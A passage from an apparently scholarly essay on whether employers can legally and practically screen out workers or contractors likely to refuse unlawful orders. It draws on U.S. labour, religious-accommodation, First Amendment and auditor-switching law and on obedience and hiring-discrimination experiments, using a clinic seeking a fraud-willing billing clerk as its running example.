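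American law gives applicants with religious objections more protection than the Strasbourg court gave Grimmark. Title VII requires employers to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Since *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), an employer claiming hardship has had to show a substantial burden on its business. The duty also covers hiring, as in *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015). The clothing company had turned down Samantha Elauf, who wore a headscarf to her interview, because a manager thought the scarf would break its dress code. She had not asked for an exemption. The Supreme Court held that an employer may not reject an applicant to avoid accommodating her religion, even if it only suspects that she will need an accommodation.

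An American midwife in Grimmark's position could also rely on the Church Amendments (1973), named after Senator Frank Church. They forbid hospitals that receive certain federal health funds to discriminate in employment against staff who refuse on religious or moral grounds to assist with abortions. They cover a person's convictions about abortion as well as past refusals, so they could protect a midwife who has said she would refuse but has not yet done so.

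Oddly, an American employer may have to hire someone it expects to refuse lawful work for religious reasons, but it can usually turn away someone it expects to refuse to commit fraud. The newly trained clerk might have a stronger claim if she could show the manager rejected her because her faith forbids her to lie. The clinic could hardly argue that losing the proceeds of fraud was an undue hardship.

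### Asking for compliance outright

Some employers have asked applicants to promise compliance. In the early twentieth century, many American employers hired only workers who promised not to join a union, an agreement that became known as a yellow-dog contract. Kansas made it a crime to demand one. In 1911 a railway superintendent named Coppage told a switchman to sign a promise to leave his union or lose his job. The switchman refused, Coppage fired him, and the state convicted Coppage. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Coppage v. Kansas* (1915), reasoning that the employer was as free to set the condition as the worker was to reject it.

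The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 made yellow-dog contracts, in which workers promised not to join a union, unenforceable in federal courts, and the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 made it unlawful for employers to demand them. Employers had to put this demand to workers, usually in writing. An employer who instead chose workers who seemed unlikely to join a union also broke the 1935 Act, but this was harder to police because it left much less evidence.

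The First Amendment limits what government employers may ask of applicants. In 1980 Governor James Thompson of Illinois, a Republican, froze hiring across about 60,000 state jobs and required his office's permission for any exception. The office considered whether applicants had voted in Republican primaries and whether they had the support of party officials. James Moore, one of the people who sued, said he had not been hired as a prison guard because he lacked that support.

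In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government may not make hiring, promotion or transfer depend on support for a party unless party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for the job. The Court had already restricted political dismissals, and it rejected the appeals court's view that hiring was different. Justice Scalia, dissenting, defended patronage as an old American practice that elected legislatures should be free to keep or abolish. The ruling does not bind private employers, but together with Heffernan's case it gives an applicant a good argument if a government employer rejects her because it expects her to support the other party.

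The federal government recently tested these limits. In May 2025, the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued a "Merit Hiring Plan" with four essay questions for applicants. The questions applied to every posting at grade GS-5, roughly the entry level for college graduates, and above, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group, acknowledged in its complaint against the plan that some questions covered matters such as work ethic and efficiency. The third question asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. It also asked them to name one or two that were significant to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*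 (2025).

Ascher and Harris (2025) argued in *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem* that this was an unlawful test of political loyalty. Three federal unions sued over the question that November. The government replied that there was no evidence the question had hurt anyone's chances of getting a job (Law360, *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al*). The judge had still not ruled by June 2026, and the unions asked an appeals court to order him to rule (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Worker Unions Ask Court to Force Loyalty Question Ruling*, 2026).

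On 11 September 2026, Judge George O'Toole blocked OPM from requiring agencies to use the question while the case continues. The question had already appeared in more than 70,000 job postings, according to a statement from one of the groups representing the unions (Santizo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants*). OPM had said that answering was optional and would not affect hiring. But the judge noted that political appointees would review the answers before agencies made their final choices, and he thought the unions would probably win (Gruenberg, 2026, *Judge stays Trump regime’s ‘loyalty question’ for federal job applicants*).

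The judge found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers that applicants had already given, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*. An applicant who had named the wrong executive order, or none, could still be turned down for a job because of it.

Two weeks later, OPM replaced the question with one that deals less with applicants' politics and more with their ability to follow instructions (Wagner, 2026, *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*). Rutan and the cases before it concern political belief and association, so they give an applicant little help against a question about obedience. The clinic's manager could ask such a question too.

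### Why employers may ask about obedience

Nearly all the instructions an employee receives are lawful, and American law has long obliged employees to follow them. An employer can reasonably want someone who will do the work as asked and get on with colleagues, and avoid an applicant who seems likely to dispute every instruction. In a small clinic, a clerk who keeps misreading the billing rules and holding back valid claims could leave the staff unpaid. Courts have given weight to these needs. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the employer's right to organise its work, and the U.S. Supreme Court recognises exceptions to its rule against political dismissals so that public services can work efficiently.

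Employers could also argue that a ban on selecting by disposition would burden them, because anyone they turned down could allege that the interviewer had found her too principled. The employer would then have to defend a judgement it may never have written down. The Fourth Circuit had a similar worry when it ruled against Dellinger, who could at least point to an earlier lawsuit.

This is a good case against a general ban, but a much weaker one against a ban limited to unlawful orders, since no employer has a legitimate need for a clerk who will commit fraud. Violations of the narrower ban would be hard to prove, though. A manager who wants honest billing and one who wants inflated claims can both ask applicants how they feel about following instructions and prefer the person who sounds most willing. Either could use a personality test instead, if such tests are accurate enough. An applicant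 who learned of the question or test still could not tell whether the manager wanted honest billing or inflated claims.

Premise 1 is therefore much easier to defend for dispositions than for past acts. Employers may choose people because they seem unlikely to refuse, except where special rules cover unions, religion, political tests for public jobs and perhaps discrimination complaints.

A manager takes a larger risk if he asks applicants directly whether they would commit fraud. Suppose he asks each applicant whether she would bill a short visit as a long one, and hires the first who says yes. An honest applicant who walks out may still have no retaliation claim, but she can tell the government what he asked. Liability under the False Claims Act depends on whether the clinic knew its claims were false, and his question would be strong evidence that it did. He is safer if he asks only whether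 applicants follow instructions, but then he learns less about who would commit fraud.

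## Replacing a contractor or a striking workforce

An employer who cannot identify compliant people at an interview can wait until someone refuses and then give the work to somebody else. If the employer fires the person who refused, anti-retaliation law usually applies. But labour law sometimes lets an employer permanently replace striking workers without this counting as dismissal, and businesses are mostly free to drop one contractor and hire another.

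### Strikers

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who strike over pay and conditions, so an employer may not fire them for refusing to work. The employer may still hire permanent replacements and keep them after the strike ends.

This rule comes from a dispute at Mackay Radio & Telegraph. Its San Francisco staff went on strike at midnight on Friday 4 October 1935, after talks over a union agreement had stalled. The company brought in men from Los Angeles, Chicago and New York and promised eleven of them that they could stay permanently. The strike had little support in other cities, and by Monday evening some of the San Francisco men wanted to return before they lost their jobs. A supervisor told the strikers they could come back, except for eleven he named, who would have to apply to an executive in New York. Only five of the newcomers stayed. Six of the eleven named men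 went back to work, but the other five, all prominent in the union, did not.

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order reinstating five strikers with lost pay, because the NLRB had evidence that the company had refused to take them back because of their union work. Although the company lost, employers have relied on the decision ever since. Before discussing the five men, Justice Roberts wrote that an employer who has not otherwise broken the National Labor Relations Act keeps "the right to protect and continue his business" by filling strikers' places, and does not have to discharge the replacements when the strikers want to return.

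Nobody had asked the Court to decide whether permanently replacing strikers was itself unlawful discrimination. *All Mackay Says* (Kaltenbach, 2015) explains that the Board expressly left that question open because it could win on the easier ground that the company had singled out union activists, and because it wanted the justices to concentrate on whether the Act was constitutional. The Court's passage on replacement therefore did not affect the result, but later courts treated it as law. In 1964 the Board began to presume that employers who hired permanent replacements did so to keep the business running, unless someone showed an unlawful purpose.

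An employer may not, however, permanently replace workers who strike because it has broken the Act. It must also fill the jobs before treating strikers as replaced. In *NLRB v. International Van Lines* (1972), a removal company told strikers that it was permanently replacing them before it had hired anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court treated this as an unlawful discharge and held that the strikers were entitled to their jobs back.

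A replaced striker also legally remains an employee, which matters when a job later opens up. The leading case involved the Laidlaw Corporation, a wire manufacturer in Peru, Indiana. In January 1966, 70 of its 99 employees struck for higher pay. The day before the strike, the plant manager read them a speech warning that anyone the company replaced would "Lose Forever" the right to work there. During the strike, he told a foreman to replace the strikers as fast as possible and to get rid of the most senior ones, whom he regarded as troublemakers.

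The strikers gave up in February and offered to return. By then the company had filled all but five of their jobs. It considered a striker only for vacancies that existed on the day he applied, and if there were none it recorded him as terminated. The company offered one striker, William Massey, his old job at his old pay, but only as a new employee without his seniority or holiday rights. Over the next five weeks it hired about fifty new people and kept advertising for more.

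In *Laidlaw Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (1969), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed with the Board that this was unlawful. Strikers who have offered to return are entitled to their jobs as the replacements leave, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere or the employer has a legitimate and substantial business reason to refuse them. The court accepted that Laidlaw could keep the people it had hired during the strike, because it might not have found anyone without offering permanent jobs. But that did not justify hiring new people afterwards while the strikers were waiting. The Board also treated the "Lose Forever" speech as an unlawful threat.

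Critics object that replacing strikers has the same effect as firing them. When the strike ends, a permanently replaced worker has no wages, just like a fired one, and his colleagues can see that he lost his job by striking. The right of recall partly answers this objection. It was very valuable at Laidlaw, where the company made enough new hires that it could have taken back most of the strikers instead, but it helps much less where the replacements stay for years. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the right ever expires, and according to a Justice Department brief in a later case, the Board does not automatically count a long layoff of the replacements as a vacancy.

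Some labour lawyers would therefore ban permanent replacement altogether. Kaltenbach, who was about to join a law firm that represents unions, proposed a narrower rule requiring the employer to prove that it could not have kept operating without offering permanent jobs. That seems reasonable, because the employer knows whom it tried to recruit and on what terms, while the strikers can only guess. The rule would also hold employers to the justification Justice Roberts gave. The Board could make the change itself, since the Supreme Court has said the Act allows the present presumption but does not require it.

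Labour law need not allow employers to replace strikers permanently. A Canadian judge once approved Justice Roberts's remarks as a statement of Canadian law too, but Canadian employers do not permanently replace strikers (OnLabor, *Why Canadian Employers Do Not Permanently Replace Strikers*).

An American employer can sometimes go further and replace a whole workforce with one that is easier to deal with. Sands Manufacturing made water heaters in Cleveland. In the summer of 1935, it wanted to run its machine shop with newer workers who had experience there, while longer-serving men from other departments were laid off. The union's contract allowed this, but the union told the company to transfer the longer-serving men or close the plant. The company closed the plant, signed a contract with a rival union within two weeks, and reopened with new workers, most of them members of that union.

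In *Labor Board v. Sands Manufacturing Co* (1939), the Supreme Court found no adequate evidence for the Labor Board's view that the company had dismissed its workers for union activity. The workers had repudiated their agreement, so the company could treat the relationship as over and hire others. A witness recalled the superintendent saying, two months earlier, that a rival union would be better because it was more conservative and less likely to strike. The Court gave this little weight because the superintendent was not senior enough to speak for the company, and the company had dealt openly with the workers' union for more than a year.

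None of this helps the clinic much if it wants to replace a billing clerk who refuses to commit fraud, because the telegraph operators, the workers in Cleveland and Grimmark had all refused lawful work. The False Claims Act also has no separate category for permanent replacement, so replacing the clerk would count as discharging her.

### Private contractors

The clinic has more freedom to replace workers who refuse if another firm employs them. Suppose the clinic already sends its billing to a contractor, whose clerks jointly object to something the clinic wants. If the clinic ends the contract, the clerks lose their jobs, but the clinic was never their employer.

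Labour law has dealt with this situation mostly where the contractor's workers have joined a union. The NLRB's rule goes back to *Malbaff Landscape Construction* (1968), in which a union picketed a building project because a non-union subcontractor was working there. The picketing forced the general contractors to stop using the subcontractor, whose employees lost the work because they were not union members. A union breaks the law if it causes an employer to discriminate against workers for that reason. But the Board held that this union had not done so, because the general contractors did not directly employ the workers who lost their jobs, according to its later decision applying the rule, *Local Union No. 180, Carpenters*.

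By the same reasoning, a business that stops dealing with a firm because the firm's employees have unionised does not discriminate against those employees. It would break the law if it fired its own staff for unionising.

The main exception to the Malbaff rule concerns joint employers. Two companies can both count as a worker's employer, for example if one pays her and the other decides her hours and duties. A customer that is a joint employer cannot rely on the rule, because ending the contract amounts to discharging its own workers. Many of these disputes therefore depend on whether the customer was a joint employer, even where its motive is fairly clear.

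The software company Computer Associates fought a retaliation case for nine years. In 1991 it hired Cushman & Wakefield, a property management firm, to supply engineers for its new building in Islandia, New York. The engineers voted 5–0 to join a union the following year, and then supported an attempt to unionise Computer Associates' own staff at the site. That attempt failed in a unanimous vote on 25 March 1993. Eight days later, the company's on-site manager told the engineers that the Cushman contract was over.

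An administrative judge found that Computer Associates had broken the law by ending the contract out of hostility to the union. The Board did not think that was enough and sent the case back for him to decide whether the company was a joint employer. He found that it was, and the Board ordered the company to offer Cushman the contract again and, if Cushman declined, to hire the engineers itself.

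In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2002), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit threw out that order. Before the 1992 election, the union had signed an agreement naming Cushman as the engineers' only employer, and the Board had not explained how it could now find otherwise. The company had not contested the finding that it interrogated and threatened workers over the union, so it still had to stop doing so, but it did not have to restore the contract or compensate the engineers.

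The same court ruled similarly on CNN, which had replaced a unionised contractor with its own non-union workforce (Justia, *NLRB v. CNN America, Inc*, 2017). The court rejected the Board's finding that CNN had been a joint employer, because the Board had not explained why it departed from its earlier decisions. But it upheld three other violations that did not depend on that finding, including discrimination against the contractor's union members when CNN hired its own staff. CNN would have run less risk by hiring another contractor, but because it took the work in-house, it was choosing among applicants as an employer and the rule from Phelps Dodge applied.

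A customer can also let a contract expire. Google hired Cognizant in 2019 to supply a team in Austin, Texas, for YouTube Music. The workers voted for a union, and the Board treated Google as their joint employer. But the contract, which the companies had renewed several times, expired in February 2024, and the workers' jobs ended with it. In April 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the case was moot and vacated the Board's order, according to Proskauer's *D.C. Circuit Erases NLRB Joint Employer Order After Google-Cognizant Contract Lapses* (2025). The ruling did not establish that Google let the contract lapse because of the union. Still, a customer with short contracts can let one expire for many reasons, and by the time a court hears the case, there may be no relationship left to bargain over.

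The Board keeps changing its standard for when a customer counts as a joint employer. It adopted a broad test in 2015. McEwan (2016), an employers' lawyer, warned builders that under this test a general contractor that was a joint employer could probably no longer end a subcontract over union issues. The Board adopted a narrower rule in 2020. It tried to replace that rule with another broad one in 2023, but a Texas court struck down the new rule before it took effect (NLRB, 2026). In February 2026 the Board formally restored the 2020 rule. According to *NLRB Formally Withdraws Biden-Era Joint Employer Standard* (Lou-Magnuson, Pedrow and Kim, 2026), this rule covers a company only if it shares or jointly decides the workers' essential terms of employment. Most customers who let a contractor manage its own staff fall outside that definition.

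A company takes a greater risk if it controls what happens to another firm's workers. In 1980, Esmark, a holding company, wanted to sell its meat-packing business. Two of the plants, in Georgia and Oklahoma, had an expensive union contract, and Esmark's managers planned to close them, discharge the staff and reopen on cheaper terms. In *Esmark, Inc* (1994), the Board held the parent company liable without treating it as the workers' direct employer, because the ban on anti-union discrimination covers "an employer" and is not limited to "his employees". The Board later refused to extend this reasoning to Computer Associates, which had ended a contract with an independent firm. The result is a little strange, because a customer may break the law if it pressures its contractor into firing one union member, but may be acting legally if it drops the contractor and so puts all the contractor's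 workers on the site out of a job.

Whistleblower law could be stricter here. The False Claims Act also covers contractors, so a freelance biller dropped for refusing to inflate claims has a good case. A billing company might sue on the same grounds, though the Act's reference to "terms and conditions of employment" fits a company awkwardly. If the clinic never hires a firm because it expects the firm to be difficult, the firm's case is no stronger than a rejected applicant's and probably weaker. Premise 1 is therefore easier to defend when the employer is choosing firms than when it is choosing employees, and an operator that buys access to an AI model is choosing a firm.

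### Government contractors and bidders

Public bodies have less freedom than private customers to replace a contractor, because the First Amendment binds them. The Supreme Court extended the amendment's protection to government contractors in two 1996 decisions.

Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticised its board of commissioners in public. The commissioners ended his contract, and he said this was retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects an independent contractor whose government contract can be ended at will, much as it protects a public employee. A court must weigh the contractor's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest, as a customer, in getting the work done well. The government also wins if it shows that it would have ended the contract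 anyway.

*O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* concerned political support. The police in Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of towing companies that they called in turn. The owner of O'Hare alleged that the city took his company off the list after he refused to give money to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The Court held that he could sue. Justice Scalia dissented in both cases, defending patronage as he had in *Rutan*.

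Both men already had a working relationship with the government, and the Court said in Umbehr's case that it was not deciding whether a bidder without one was protected. The appeals courts have since disagreed with one another on that question. In *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), the Third Circuit refused to protect someone who wanted a public contract but had no ongoing commercial relationship with the public body. It read the 1996 decisions as limited to existing relationships and was reluctant to extend them on its own initiative.

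The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006). Renda had submitted the lowest bid for a construction project and alleged that Lubbock rejected it because the company had sued another public body in Texas. The court saw no good reason to protect contractors but not bidders, since the Constitution already protects applicants for public jobs as well as employees.

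The Fifth Circuit's argument is stronger. A company that depends on public work has as much reason to keep quiet if officials can refuse its next bid as if they can cancel its current contract. But the Third Circuit's caution has a practical basis, as the Fourth Circuit's did in Dellinger's case. Every tender has several losing bidders, and any of them could allege retaliation.

In *Alpha Energy Savers v. Hansen* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied the balancing test to a refusal to award contracts. A federal judge cited that case in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and also noted that the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

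These decisions mainly protect what contractors say and whom they support. A firm that quietly declines to do part of the work has a weaker claim, because the government can say it wanted the whole job done. The clerk's billing firm could rely on these decisions if a public hospital dropped it for publicly accusing the hospital of fraud. If the firm had only returned the inflated claims unfiled, it would probably need the False Claims Act.

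### Auditors

A company's auditor is an outside contractor that checks the accounts and should refuse to approve them if they would mislead investors. Yet the company chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. Switching auditors in the hope of a more favorable report is known as opinion shopping.

American law has tried to limit this without giving auditors a right to keep the work. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent directors hires and oversees a listed company's auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts do not formally choose the auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, also forbids directors and officers to coerce an auditor in a way that could make the accounts misleading. When the SEC adopted this rule in 2003, it said that they might break it by, for example, cancelling an audit because the auditor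 had objected to the company's accounting.

Otherwise the company may change auditors, but it has to do so in public. It must report the change to the SEC within four business days, and the report must state:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed
- whether its reports for the past two years contained an adverse opinion or a qualification
- whether the two sides disagreed, over roughly the same period, about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, on a point serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had they not settled it
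- whether the company had already consulted the new auditor about how to treat a particular transaction or what opinion it might give

The company must then ask the old auditor for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees with this account, and must publish the letter. If the company hides a disagreement, the auditor may therefore reveal it in the letter.

American auditing standards also require the incoming auditor, before it finally accepts the work, to ask its predecessor about management's honesty, any disagreements over accounting or auditing, and why the predecessor thinks the company is changing auditors. The predecessor needs the company's permission to answer, because its work is confidential. If the company refuses permission or limits the answers, the new auditor must ask why and consider whether to take the job.

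A new auditor learns of its predecessor's objections, which serve as a warning about the client. A rejected billing clerk has no similar safeguard, and her refusal counts against her.

It is hard to measure whether companies can still shop successfully for auditors. Early American research found that companies switched auditors more often after a bad report, but were no more likely than others to get a good one afterwards. Switching may still have helped, because companies that receive bad reports are often in real financial trouble, and most auditors would say so. If a failing company has an 80% chance of another bad report from its present auditor and a 60% chance from a new one, switching improves its chances even though it will probably get a bad report either way.

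Clive Lennox (2000) dealt with this problem in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, a study of listed British companies. He estimated how a company's finances, its previous audit report and a change of auditor affected the report it received, then used the estimates to predict what report each company would have received had it made the opposite choice about switching auditors. He found that companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had done so, which suggests that they were shopping for opinions with some success, partly by keeping auditors who were already lenient.

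The result depends on how well his model predicts reports that no auditor wrote. Managers also know things about their companies that published accounts do not show, and these might explain both the switch and the later report. But the finding gives reason not to rely on disclosure alone, because British law already required a resigning auditor to state any circumstances that shareholders or creditors ought to know about. Disclosure after a change of auditor also does not address companies that keep a lenient auditor.

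## How well employers can screen people, and what it costs them

A company that wants a lenient auditor can look at the reports each firm has signed. The newly trained billing clerk has no such record, so the clinic's manager has to predict what she would do from an interview, a test or whatever else he can find out about her. The law mostly allows this, but premise 2 also requires his predictions to be accurate, and premise 3 requires a more compliant clerk to be available at a bearable cost.

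### Predicting who will obey

Much of the evidence on who obeys harmful orders comes from a method that the psychologist Stanley Milgram devised in the early 1960s. A researcher tells a volunteer to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks are fake, but the volunteer doesn't know that.

In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) studied people who had taken part in a French version of Milgram's obedience experiment, staged as a television game show. The participants were adults from the Paris area who believed they were helping to film a pilot. Each asked a contestant questions and punished wrong answers with shocks that rose in 20-volt steps to 460 volts. The contestant, who was working with the researchers, cried out, then begged to stop, and eventually fell silent. If the participant hesitated, the host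 urged them on up to five times.

About eight months later, 66 of the participants answered a telephone survey without knowing it was connected to the show. They rated themselves on 40 adjectives that measure five broad personality traits. People who had given stronger shocks tended to be more conscientious (a correlation of 0.34) and more agreeable (0.26), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other three traits had no detectable relationship with shock strength. People on the political left gave weaker shocks. Among women, but not men, those who had joined strikes and protests or said they might also gave weaker shocks.

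These correlations are modest and come from a small sample. The true correlation for conscientiousness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.54. The researchers measured personality eight months after the show, so taking part might have changed how people described themselves, although that seems unlikely after so long.

A dishonest manager might still welcome the result, since honest employers look for the same traits. But conscientiousness probably does not work the same way in a billing office. On the game show, the host and the rules both required another shock. A clerk who is told to inflate a claim has to choose between her manager and the billing rules, and a conscientious person may well choose the rules. The manager turned down the newly trained clerk because she seemed careful.

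An experiment at a Dutch university tested something closer to whistleblowing. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange had a researcher ask 149 students to write a glowing invitation to a study that had supposedly distressed earlier volunteers. About 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him to an ethics committee. According to Bègue and colleagues, none of the standard personality measures distinguished the students who obeyed from those who did not.

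### Faked answers and changed situations

Job applicants have a reason to distort their answers, unlike the participants in the French survey, for whom nothing depended on the results. Anyone can see that an employer prefers "organised" to "careless" and "cooperative" to "harsh", and can answer accordingly. If all applicants exaggerate to the same degree, their ranking stays the same. If some exaggerate more than others, the manager partly selects people who are good at presenting themselves, and those people may or may not inflate claims.

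Asking applicants how they would react to an improper order has another drawback, because people are poor judges of what they would do. The Dutch researchers described their experiment to 138 other students and asked how they would behave. Fewer than 4% said they would comply, and nearly two-thirds said they would report the researcher. A manager who rejected everyone with a principled answer would therefore turn away many applicants who would have obeyed.

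Behaviour also depends heavily on the situation. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's *Meta-Milgram* combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, because obedience had varied so much among them. On the French show, 81% of participants went to the end when the host stayed on stage, compared with 28% when she left early on and the players continued alone. Only seven people took part in that second version, but the result resembled Milgram's when his researcher left the room.

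Personality still matters. Bègue and colleagues cite an estimate that the changes Milgram made to the situation had effects equivalent to correlations of 0.30 to 0.40, about as strong as the correlation they found for conscientiousness. But an employer controls the situation, so the clinic's manager may get further by standing at the clerk's desk while she enters the codes than by testing her personality beforehand. He can't stand there all day, though, and a clerk who complies while he watches may bill honestly once he leaves.

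Premise 2 is therefore weak for applicants without a record. A manager who screens them can probably do somewhat better than chance, but he will still hire some people who refuse and reject some who would have complied.

### Applicants who reveal where they stand

Screening is easier when the applicant has already revealed something about herself. Researchers have tested how employers respond to such information by sending fictitious job applications that differ only in whether the applicant supports a union. Union support is an imperfect stand-in for a tendency to refuse unlawful orders, but employers have a similar reason to avoid union supporters, whom they may expect to resist them later.

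For *Hiring Discrimination against Pro-Union Applicants*, Baert and Omey answered 280 private-sector job advertisements in Flanders, Belgium, between October 2013 and March 2014. Each employer received two applications from equally qualified young men, one who mentioned belonging to the youth wing of a trade union and one who mentioned belonging to a drama club. The union members received 40 interview invitations, 22% fewer than the 51 that the drama club members received. The gap was wider in sectors where more workers belonged to unions. When the researchers also counted weaker signs of interest, such as a request for more information, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

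A much larger German study, *Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat* (Nüß, 2023), sent pairs of applications to 4,357 firms from 2017 to 2019, for jobs ranging from office clerk to mechatronic technician. Employers invited 34.0% of the union members to an interview and 40.3% of the others. Firms with fewer than six employees showed no such preference. Discrimination was strongest among firms that were in well-unionised sectors but had no collective agreement with a union, and so had most to lose if their staff organised.

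Employers might have reacted more to an applicant's decision to mention a union on a CV, which could look naive or combative, than to the membership itself. In 2021 Nüß therefore tried a subtler signal, linking some applications for office jobs to a Twitter account. One version of the account shared news, hobbies and football, and the other also shared posts from German unions. The pro-union account lowered the chance of an invitation by 3.4 percentage points, even though some recruiters presumably never looked at it. Employers were no more likely to ask these applicants about pay, which suggests that they were not simply expecting higher pay demands.

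In the United States, by contrast, *Blacklist or Short List* (Kreisberg and Wilmers 2022) found that employers called back union supporters as often as other applicants. Kreisberg and Wilmers sent 1,025 applications for entry-level jobs in Chicago that did not require a degree. They suggest, from interviews and survey data, that American unions have become so weak that employers no longer bother to screen out union supporters.

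That explanation fits the Belgian and German findings, where employers discriminated most in the sectors with the strongest unions. It also suggests that employers screen when they expect to lose something by hiring the wrong person. A clinic that bills honestly, for example, loses nothing by hiring a clerk who would refuse to commit fraud.

All three experiments measure what employers do with information that applicants volunteer. Only the Twitter test required recruiters to look anything up, and the application gave them the link. The experiments show that many employers are willing to screen, but not that employers can recognise a union supporter who keeps quiet. They also stop at the interview, so they cannot show whom the employers would have hired.

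These studies would be hard to repeat with whistleblowers, because few people put a refusal to commit fraud on a CV, whereas Belgian and German applicants do list their memberships. A laboratory study, *Nobody Likes a Rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013), is fairly close to such a test. Its participants worked in groups, could lie for money, and could report members who lied. In groups with fixed membership, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their own members, they generally shunned people who had reported others, even if nobody in the group was lying. Dishonest groups then formed in which no one reported anything. However, the participants could see who had reported a lie, which employers often can't do.

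### Applicants who screen themselves out

An employer may not need to identify the people he wants to avoid if they leave on their own. *Job Applicant Screening by a Japanese Transplant* (Saltzman, 1995) examines a Japanese-owned car parts plant whose managers tried to avoid hiring union sympathisers in 1993 and 1994. Saltzman asked applicants in confidential questionnaires whether they would vote for a union in their current or most recent job, and the plant's management told him what happened to each application.

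Pro-union applicants were much more likely to withdraw, or to quit soon after they started, and this was the main reason the plant ended up with fewer union supporters. Saltzman found only weak evidence that managers favoured anti-union applicants when they made job offers. The pro-union applicants may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as having better jobs to go to, so it is unclear how much their views on unions affected their decisions to withdraw or quit.

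Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) provide more direct evidence of this sorting in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. They reasoned that if many people dislike doing immoral work, employers will have to pay more for it, and the people who mind it least will take the jobs.

The researchers first compared survey respondents' ratings of how immoral various industries were with official Swiss data on hourly pay. After adjusting for differences between workers, jobs and industries, they found that an industry one standard deviation higher in perceived immorality paid about 7% to 15% more, depending on which industries they included and who did the rating. The industries that people rated as immoral included tobacco wholesaling, weapons manufacturing and lending. Jobs in these industries may also pay more for reasons the data don't capture, such as unusual skills or the risk that the industry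 will shrink.

The researchers therefore created small labour markets in a laboratory, where they could change the morality of a job and keep everything else the same. In the first experiment, 240 people began with a game in which they could lie for money at the expense of someone else and a charity. About 28% did. The participants then competed in groups of six for jobs advising a client who had to choose among ten options. Nine options paid the client and increased a donation to UNICEF for malaria treatment, while the tenth paid nothing and reduced the donation. In some groups the job was to recommend a good option, and in others it was to recommend the bad one and tell the client it was the best.

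Over 15 rounds, the dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 Swiss francs more than the honest one, whose wage settled near 2.90 francs. The gap did not shrink with experience, although everyone could see what the others were earning. People who had lied in the opening game offered to do the dishonest job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for the rest. More than a fifth of the rest never offered to do it at any wage. The two groups behaved alike in the honest job.

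Participants in that experiment could reduce the harm by refusing the dishonest jobs, because some then went unfilled. In a second experiment, with 354 people, computer players took any job that people refused, so refusing changed nothing for the victims. The harmful job now involved choosing a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. People who had lied earlier were still 21.5 percentage points more likely to end up in the job. By the last five rounds, the job paid about 0.95 francs, almost twice the wage that Schneider and colleagues predicted for workers who cared only about money.

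Many people will give up money to avoid personally doing something they consider wrong, even if someone else will do it anyway. The billing clerk may refuse to send the claim for the same reason, even knowing that a colleague will send it.

The second experiment also suggests that employers who screen for compliant workers may not get full compliance. Workers who took the harmful job could give up 0.20 francs of their own pay to reduce the amount sent to the NRA. They did so in about 34% of cases, compared with 17% for the equivalent generous choice in a job that helped the gun-safety group. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite. They cautiously suggest that the higher wages made generosity easier to afford, or that people were trying to make up for what they had agreed to do. Similarly, a billing clerk might accept a job and then inflate fewer claims than her manager wants.

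### What a compliant clerk would cost

Based on the Swiss data, willing workers cost perhaps a tenth more in pay, which a clinic that makes enough from fraud could easily afford. The premium in the laboratory was much larger relative to the basic wage, but the sums were small, and most of what the participants earned depended on a few francs. Neither figure includes the extra pay a clerk might want for risking prosecution, because weapons manufacturing and everything the participants did were legal.

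Higher pay also attracts the right people only if they know what the job involves, as the laboratory workers did from their full instructions. The clinic can't realistically advertise for someone to inflate claims, and if it offers high pay without explaining why, it will attract honest clerks as well as dishonest ones. The honest clerks will find out what the manager wants after they start, and some will then leave, as the union supporters did at the car parts plant. By then the clerks will know about the fraud and can report it.

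Premise 3 is fairly plausible for lawful but distasteful work, because applicants can see what the job is and decide whether the pay is worth it. It is less plausible for fraud. The clinic may be able to afford the wage, but it has to hide the job's real nature from the people it wants to deter, so they can't screen themselves out.

### When screening pays

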